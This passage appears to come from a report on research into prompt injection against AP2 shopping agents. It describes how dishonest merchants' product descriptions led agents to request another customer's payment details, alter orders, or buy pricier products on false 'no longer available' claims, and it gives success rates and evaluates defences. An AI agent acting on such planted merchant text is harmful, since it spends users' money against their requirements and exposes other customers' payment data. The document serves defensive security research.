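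Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) demonstrated this in *Whispers of Wealth* with an AP2 shopping agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They put an instruction in one product's description and asked the agent for outdoor basketball shoes. The agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, although the product clearly conflicted with the user's requirements in six of them. The signatures remained valid. The researchers tested only one request and one model. They measured the ranking, so the test doesn't show how many users would have approved the purchase.

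Louck and colleagues ran a much larger test on the sample agents that come with AP2. In their attacks, a dishonest merchant controlled the product descriptions.

| What the merchant's text was meant to do | Model | Attack success | What the attack leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch another customer's payment details | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 cases | A request for the wrong account |
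| Alter the order | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 cases | An order that differs from the listing |
| Steer the agent to a dearer product with a false claim | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 cases | Nothing inconsistent |

The first two rates come from a third round of wording. In the first round they were 32% and 14%, so the higher figures apply to an attacker who has practised. The third attack's success rate depended heavily on the model. It was 23.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 41.1% with GPT-5.5 and 1.2% with Claude Opus 5.

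That third attack uses a false statement rather than a command. For example, the merchant says that the cheaper product is no longer available and that a more expensive one has replaced it. The agent then buys from a real listing at the displayed price. A reviewer could make the same claim, though the researchers tested only merchants' text.

The claim's effect also depended on how it reached the assistant. Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it in, but when the assistant fetched it from a web page, two of the four wordings worked in 12 out of 12 trials. The same page without the claim never changed the recommendation.

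### Which limits catch which orders

Louck and colleagues then collected manipulated orders from 27 models and ran them through AP2's checks for permitted sellers and prices. They also designed a check that compares the order with the listing as the agent first saw it and rejects any item, price or payee that doesn't match.

| What the attack did | Orders | AP2's seller and price limits | Comparison with the listing |
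|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected the payment | 634 | Rejected all | Catches it |
| Raised the price above the listing | 534 | Rejected all | Catches it |
| Added an item without raising the total | 597 | Accepted all | Catches it |
| Chose a dearer product | 567 | Rejected all with a tight price limit; a generous one lets them through | Doesn't catch it |

The two kinds of check complement each other, and neither has to interpret the merchant's text. But AP2's limits work only if a developer sets them. Its sample agent for users who are present leaves the list of limits empty. AP2's code treats an empty list as no limits, so the user's attention is the main protection in that mode.

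The comparison with the listing produced no false alarms in the researchers' tests, but it accepted all 68 orders it checked from the false-claim attack, because those orders matched their listings exactly. To catch them, Louck and colleagues propose asking the user whenever the agent picks a more expensive product than the cheapest one that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68 orders.

The rule also interrupts legitimate purchases. The researchers tested it on 24 legitimate requests in which the more expensive product was the right choice. It required confirmation for all 16 requests that gave no budget and for none of the 8 that gave one, because it treats a budget as permission to spend.

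Louck and colleagues say that stating a budget removes these interruptions without weakening the protection. That seems overstated, because if a user allows $40 and a false claim moves the agent from a $25 kettle to a $39 one, the same rule would apparently let the order through without asking the user. A developer could still show the cheaper kettle on the approval screen. The rule also doesn't flag a product that is the cheapest match, so it would have let an agent buy the fake $6 candle.
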